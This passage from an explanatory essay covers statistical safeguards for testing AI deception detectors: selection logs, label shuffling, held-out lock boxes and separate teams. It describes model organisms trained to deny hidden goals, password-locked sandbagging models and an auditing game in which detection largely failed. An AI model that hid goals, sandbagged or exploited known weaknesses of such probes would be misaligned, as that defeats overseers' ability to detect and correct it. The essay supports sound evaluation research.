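Safety teams often don't know how many versions of a detector they tried. Yang and Chen calculate how many uncounted attempts a team could have made with its result still being significant. For the winner at 2.4, the p-value stays below 0.05 for up to 6 independent attempts, or about 40 if the attempts have a correlation of 0.85. In either case, the result should not convince a reader who thinks the team probably tried 100 versions. The calculation assumes that the team fixed its candidates beforehand, so it doesn't apply if the team kept rewriting a judge's instructions in response to the test results.

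Yang and Chen also checked 394 claims that one model outranks the next on a public leaderboard. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be significant even before correcting for selection, so ordinary error bars would have been enough to reject most of these claims.

Sood suggests a rule for another hidden choice, whether to publish. If a team would have published its result only with a p-value below 0.05, readers should require a p-value below 0.05², or 0.0025. The winning probe's uncorrected p-value of 0.008 would fail this test.

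Selection by human judgement is the hardest kind to correct for. Suppose a researcher reads a judge's errors, drops some confusing transcripts and rewrites the definition of a lie. Conditional inference would require a rule for what the researcher would have done with every other possible set of transcripts, and nobody can write one. Simultaneous methods would require a complete list of the definitions the researcher might have written. Data splitting still works, as long as the researcher has not read the part used for testing.

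Researchers have begun to use these corrections for language models, but they seem rare in safety evaluation. The leaderboard and prompt-tuning methods all date from 2026, and no published test of a safety detector appears to use conditional inference or data thinning. In interpretability, the closest example is *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), which uses knockoffs to choose among thousands of features in a model's activations. Knockoffs are artificial features that have the same correlations as the real ones but no link to the labels. Comparing real features with their knockoffs limits the expected share of false discoveries. The study first keeps only the most active features, which is harmless because this step ignores the labels. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), an overview of the field, still lists multiple-testing methods for screening thousands of neurons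 as future work.

The table matches common selection steps to these methods, which correct only for chance in the test data.

| Selection step | Suitable method | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of a fixed list of similar probes | Simultaneous test that uses the correlation | A complete list and a good estimate of the correlation |
| Picking a probe that is far ahead of the rest | Conditional or hybrid interval | A written selection rule and roughly normal scores |
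| Picking a layer or penalty by cross-validation | Bootstrap correction or nested cross-validation | Saved held-out predictions, or time to retrain |
| Picking the best score in a published table | Data thinning | Known variances and correlations |
| Choosing among thousands of internal features | Knockoffs, or selection and testing on separate data | Realistic knockoffs, or enough data to split |
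| Trying an unknown number of versions | Calculation of how many attempts the result survives | Versions that don't depend on earlier test results |
| Rewriting a judge's instructions after reading its errors | Data splitting or new data | Test transcripts that the researcher has not read |

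## Checks and safeguards for an evaluation pipeline

Suppose a laboratory is about to release a language model and wants evidence that the model has no hidden goal. It plans to ask the model about many possible goals and run a deception probe on each denial. A lack of detections is evidence only if the probe would have caught the model lying, so the laboratory must first test the probe on known lies. It trains 12 model organisms from a near-final version of the model, each with a different hidden goal that it denies having. It then asks each organism about its own goal, where the denial is a lie, and about a goal it doesn't have, where the denial is honest. With 100 denials of each kind per organism, the laboratory has 2,400 transcripts.

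The engineers can read activations at ten layers, after any of four follow-up questions such as "Did you answer truthfully?", which makes 40 settings. They score each setting by cross-validation, holding out one organism at a time. The best setting has an average AUROC of 0.91, and they put this figure in the draft release report. The laboratory and its results are fictional, but its mistakes are common.

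### Checks in order of cost

A selection log takes a few minutes a day. Whenever someone makes a choice after seeing a result, they write down the options, the data they looked at and what they kept. An entry is a warning sign if the data behind the choice also produce the reported score. The laboratory's log has two such entries. In the first, the engineers picked the best of 40 settings by its score on all 12 organisms. In the second, they dropped a thirteenth organism because the probe scored only 0.55 on it and they concluded that the training had failed to instil the goal. Including it would lower the average from 0.91 to 0.88.

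The engineers may be right about the training, but they are using the detector's results to decide which lies count. Hollinsworth and colleagues had a similar case. Their probe scored 0.63 on an organism trained to underperform in maths, and further tests suggested that the organism did not always believe it had this goal. The score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour, but they still reported the 0.63.

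A log is meant to reveal when engineers adjust a method to raise its cross-validated score, a habit that *Machine learning for medical imaging* calls "overfitting by observer". Baygin and colleagues allow people to inspect results and change the method only on training or validation data, so the log should also record when engineers read the probe's errors. A log can't measure how much these choices inflate the score, and it will omit any choice the engineers did not recognise as one.

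For the next check, which needs only computing time, the engineers shuffle the labels so that they no longer relate to lying, then rerun the pipeline. According to *PRAISE* (2026), a workflow for scientists who reuse published AI models, AUROC should then be about 0.5, and a much higher value suggests leakage or a coding error. Ambroise and McLachlan used this test to show the bias from selecting genes outside the cross-validation folds.

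The engineers try all 40 settings on each set of shuffled labels and keep the best, because retraining only the winning probe would not account for the selection. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) found that repeating the selection on a depression dataset raised the average score on shuffled labels by 0.044 and the 95th percentile from 0.676 to 0.715. A real score of 0.70 would have looked significant only if the selection had not been repeated.

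The engineers also have to shuffle the labels by organism. All the lies from one organism concern the same goal and resemble one another, so shuffling single transcripts would make high scores look rarer by chance than they are. For each organism, the engineers toss a coin to decide whether its lies and honest denials swap labels. Twelve organisms allow 2¹², or 4,096, patterns. Swapping every label reverses the probe but leaves its score unchanged, so there are 2,048 distinct results and the smallest possible p-value is 1/2,048. With four organisms it would be 1/8, which is too large to count as significant.

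Suppose AUROC with meaningless labels varies between organisms with a standard deviation of 0.15. The average over 12 organisms then has a standard error of 0.043, and the best of 40 settings whose scores correlate at 0.5 would average about 0.57. The laboratory gets this figure instead of the 0.50 expected by chance, which confirms that choosing the best setting inflates the score. The real score is probably inflated by less than 0.07, because real settings differ in quality.

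Shuffling the labels breaks every link between text and label, including the ones that make an evaluation too easy. A probe that recognises only the words "fiction game" would fall to chance (0.5) on shuffled labels and pass the shuffled-label test. The test also tends to miss transcripts that appear in both training and test data, since the two copies often get different labels after shuffling. *bioLeak* (2026), a software package for such audits, adds a search for near-duplicates and treats the shuffled-label test as "diagnostic rather than dispositive".

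For somewhat more money, the laboratory can compare the selected score with a score on fresh data. It freezes the winning setting and samples another 2,400 denials from the same organisms. The probe scores 0.90, so luck in the sampling of transcripts added only about 0.01. But the same 12 organisms chose the setting, and new transcripts can't remove luck at that level. To measure it without building more organisms, the engineers use the definition of evaluation inflation in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026):

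inflation = AUROC of the leaky pipeline − AUROC of the safe pipeline

Both pipelines must use the same test data, so that a difference between their scores can't come from one set being harder. When the engineers repeat their analysis on the same 12 organisms with nested cross-validation, the average falls to 0.87, so the inflation is about 0.04. This comparison can't detect wrong labels or a cue that all 12 organisms share.

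A transfer table tests for shared cues, but the laboratory needs several kinds of lie to make one. It trains a probe on each kind and tests it on all of them:

| Trained on | Tested on hidden goals | Tested on role-played lies | Tested on sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goals | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Role-played lies | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Sandbagging | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.99 |

High scores on the diagonal and low ones elsewhere mean each probe has learned something specific to its own training data. The sandbagging data look the most suspicious, since a probe trained on them is nearly perfect there and close to useless on everything else. The score of 0.30 is worse than chance, as in the replication on smaller models, and layout may again be the cause. The table can't distinguish a layout effect from a real difference between kinds of lie, and it won't reveal a cue shared by all three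 datasets. If the laboratory picks the training dataset whose row has the best scores, it also has to log that choice.

The engineers look for suspect text by training a classifier that only counts words. It scores 0.80 on the hidden-goal transcripts. The organisms' real goals concern companies and products, while the goals invented for the honest denials concern politics. Deleting the suspect words is the quickest remedy, and it showed that one probe depended on a single prompt tag, but it can also remove the fact that the model is supposed to be lying about.

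Balancing the text is safer, although it addresses only the differences someone thought to look for. The engineers pair the model organisms and ask each one about its partner's goal, so every goal produces both lies and honest denials. They keep each pair on the same side of the split. The word counter's score drops to 0.50 and the probe's to 0.84. Nayan and colleagues saw a larger fall when they asked models to recognise test conversations. The AUROC of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 on ordinary data to 0.508 on prompts whose layout did not reveal their purpose.

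The last check uses models without the hidden behaviour. The engineers run the same transcripts through the original model, which has none of the goals. If a probe trained on that model's activations can still tell the two kinds of denial apart, it must be using the text. They also train two more model organisms with harmless habits, to find out whether the probe reacts to fine-tuning itself. Because of this extra training, the check takes more resources than the others, but fewer than creating a new set of models that lie.

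Hollinsworth and colleagues built such a control into one model organism. It steers enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and behaves like the original model with everyone else. At a threshold with a 2% false positive rate, their probe flagged 94% of its denials to enterprise customers and 2% of its denials to free users. The AUROC for free users was 0.75, above the chance level of 0.5, so some difference remained. Nayan and colleagues controlled for noise by running identical harmless prompts under different condition names. The measured rates differed by 0.14 percentage points on average and by at most 0.83, too little to explain the changes of several percentage points in their main results.

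A simpler detector also makes a useful control. On the eight model organisms that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested, their transformer-based probe had a median AUROC of 0.908. Asking the models a follow-up question and using the probability they gave to an admission worked just as well, at 0.913. Clean controls show that a probe avoids certain false alarms, but they don't measure the lies it misses.

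### Fixing the plan and separating the teams

The laboratory now believes that its 0.91 should be about 0.84, but it has looked at these organisms so often that it can't use them to confirm any figure. It needs a new test, and it writes the rules before anyone builds the test models. The probe, its setting and its threshold are fixed. An organism counts if its behaviour shows, before anyone runs the probe, that it pursues its goal. To pass, the probe must catch at least half of the lies from each of six new organisms while flagging no more than 2% of the honest denials. A probe with an even chance of success on each organism would have a 1 in 64 chance of catching enough lies from all six.

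A second team builds the six organisms and chooses goals that the engineers don't know. Even small groups can divide the work like this. In *Thought experiment*, a brain imaging study of one person, one author kept the true labels of 25 blocks of scans. Fifteen others, in four groups, could learn the answers only after submitting written predictions of what the person had been doing.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a larger exercise at the UK AI Security Institute. A red team of three or four people trained five models, some of which sandbagged, and chose the tests. A blue team of the same size had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had trained them. A referee enforced the rules and judged the evidence.

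The labels did not depend on any detector. Each sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when given a secret password. Benign models could score no more than 5 percentage points below the models they came from. To win, the blue team had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every benign one, and give clear evidence for each accusation.

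The teams first played a trial round with simple models, partly to check that no information leaked between them. In 40 person-hours, the blue team missed one of two sandbagging models and made no false accusations. The final round again had two sandbagging models and three benign ones. With 160 person-hours and no permission to train the models, the blue team classified one of the five correctly. It accused all three benign models, and the only model it recommended for release was sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train, it classified two of the five correctly.

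One of the benign models that the blue team accused of sandbagging was a copy of a small model the team already knew and trusted, padded with layers that did nothing. This copy serves as an unaffected-model control, and the team's methods failed on it. The team's deception probes had correctly flagged the sandbagging model that the team cleared, but the team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

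Tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right 19% of the time, so the first result is only weak evidence that the methods were actively misleading. Taylor and colleagues accept that ten models and one blue team are too few to give a reliable detection rate. The contrast with the trial round is still a warning to any laboratory that tests its detector only on organisms built with little effort to challenge it.

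After the game, the researchers found that training the second sandbagging model on one correct example would have raised its score by about 35 points, enough to expose it. The blue team had run out of time to try this. Taylor and colleagues caution that such later successes are not strong evidence that the team could have won. Anyone who knows the labels can try more methods and keep the ones that give the right answer, which separate teams are meant to prevent.

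### The final test and the report

At the fictional laboratory, the engineers submit their code and never see the six test organisms, as on TrojAI's server. They get only one attempt. *Predicting recovery following stroke* calls data held back in this way a lock box.

A lock box also has to be large enough to detect overfitting. *A preregistered, open pipeline for early cerebral palsy risk assessment* set aside 186 infants and opened their data only after registering every feature, processing step and algorithm. The AUROC was 0.77, close to the cross-validated score, which the researchers took as a sign of minimal overfitting. But only 19 of the infants belonged to the smaller class, so the margin of error is about ±0.13 by the Hanley–McNeil formula. The test could therefore have missed a fair amount of overfitting, even though the procedure was sound.

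In the laboratory's final test, the probe meets the standard on five organisms but catches only 12% of the lies from the sixth, so it fails under the rule set in advance. If the engineers repaired the probe and retested it on the same six organisms, they would be tuning it on its own test. The laboratory therefore retires the six from testing, adds them to its development set and orders new ones for the next version. Its release report gives all six results and doesn't treat the absence of a flag from the probe as sufficient evidence of honesty. Five successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate between 36% and almost 100%.

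A short form beside the main score would let readers judge the score. The table shows this form completed for the laboratory and for a published result. In the published result, Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probe on their largest Qwen model caught 73% of the steps an agent took after it began a hidden side task, at a 1% false positive rate.

| Entry | Fictional laboratory | Hollinsworth and colleagues |
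|---|---|---|
| Number of options tried | 40 settings; 13 development organisms, one of them dropped | 32 training configurations, four probe designs, three follow-up questions |
| Data used for each choice | Setting and threshold: development organisms | Configuration: 5,000 separate validation examples. Question and threshold: the test scenarios |
| Level of independence claimed | New examples, goals and organisms; labels from behaviour and training records | New examples and scenarios for the trained probe, but not for the question or threshold |
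| Effective number of models | Six for new goals in this model; one for models in general | One, in 14 scenarios |

Hollinsworth and colleagues disclosed everything in the last column, and the details are mostly reassuring. They picked the follow-up question after scoring all three on the test scenarios, but published all the scores. On this model, an alternative they did not choose usually did best, but it changed AUROC by at most 0.02. They set the threshold on the same 16,896 harmless steps that gave the false positive rate, which is too many for chance variation in individual steps to matter. The main uncertainty comes from the last entry, because thousands of steps from 14 scenarios on one model may be a poor guide to other scenarios or models.

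### Objections

Many teams will say they have too few model organisms to hold any out. Smith and colleagues consider the shortage of trustworthy examples the main bottleneck in research on deception detection. A team can use nested cross-validation and limit its claim to the kinds of organism it has, but neither step creates more evidence. If the laboratory's probe had succeeded on all six organisms, this would have shown with 95% confidence only that it works on at least 61% of such models. Raising that lower bound to 95% would require 59 successes out of 59. Even then, all 59 organisms would have deliberately trained goals, and a goal that arises by accident may look different inside the model.

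Secrecy makes results hard to reproduce. *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* recommends lock boxes and information sheets like the form above, but notes that outsiders may be unable to verify a sheet when researchers can't share the data. A laboratory could release the model organisms and selected transcripts from every retired test, as Taylor and colleagues did after their game. Until then, an outside body could hold the models and run the test. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have either a dedicated red team or a certification body test AI models before critical use. If the organisms come from a commercial model whose weights the company will never publish, readers still have to trust whoever ran the test.

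The effort required is a fair objection to only some of these measures. The blue team at the UK AI Security Institute spent 280 person-hours, or seven working weeks, on its three rounds, without counting preparation or the red team's time. Keeping a log takes almost no effort. Running all 2,048 label patterns through 40 settings and 12 splits would take 983,040 fits, but a random sample of 200 patterns needs only 96,000, or about 53 hours on one processor at two seconds per fit. Evaluators can therefore run the less demanding checks on every detector and reserve separate teams for detectors that affect a release. Small research groups will still struggle to pay for new model organisms, and a company close to a release date will be tempted to skip the test that takes weeks.

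Tests also go out of date when the model changes. A probe reads the activations of one model, so the laboratory's organisms will be of little use for its next one. Reese and colleagues found that moving trojan detectors to a new type of AI took their teams significant work, even when the general approach stayed the same. Some of the work carries over. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose their training configurations on one model, then repeated the search on two others, and in seven of eight combinations of model and probe design the original choice was still the best or second best. A laboratory can also reuse the recipe for its organisms on each new model, but once the engineers have seen the recipe, organisms made from it are familiar to them, so the second team has to invent new goals every time. How quickly a detector's old results lose value as models change is an open question.

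Finally, strict rules may discourage exploration, which is how researchers find detectors. Researchers often can't specify an exploratory analysis in advance, so *Over-optimism in unsupervised microbiome analysis* recommends that they call the work exploratory, say that they tried several methods, and check the best result on separate data where possible. In their study of misbehaviour, Järviniemi and colleagues reported the answers to their preregistered questions in one part of the results and additional analyses in another. Readers may still quote an exploratory score as if it were confirmed. Exploration also uses up test models, because engineers who have studied the sixth organism to learn why the probe missed its lies will design the next probe with that organism in mind.
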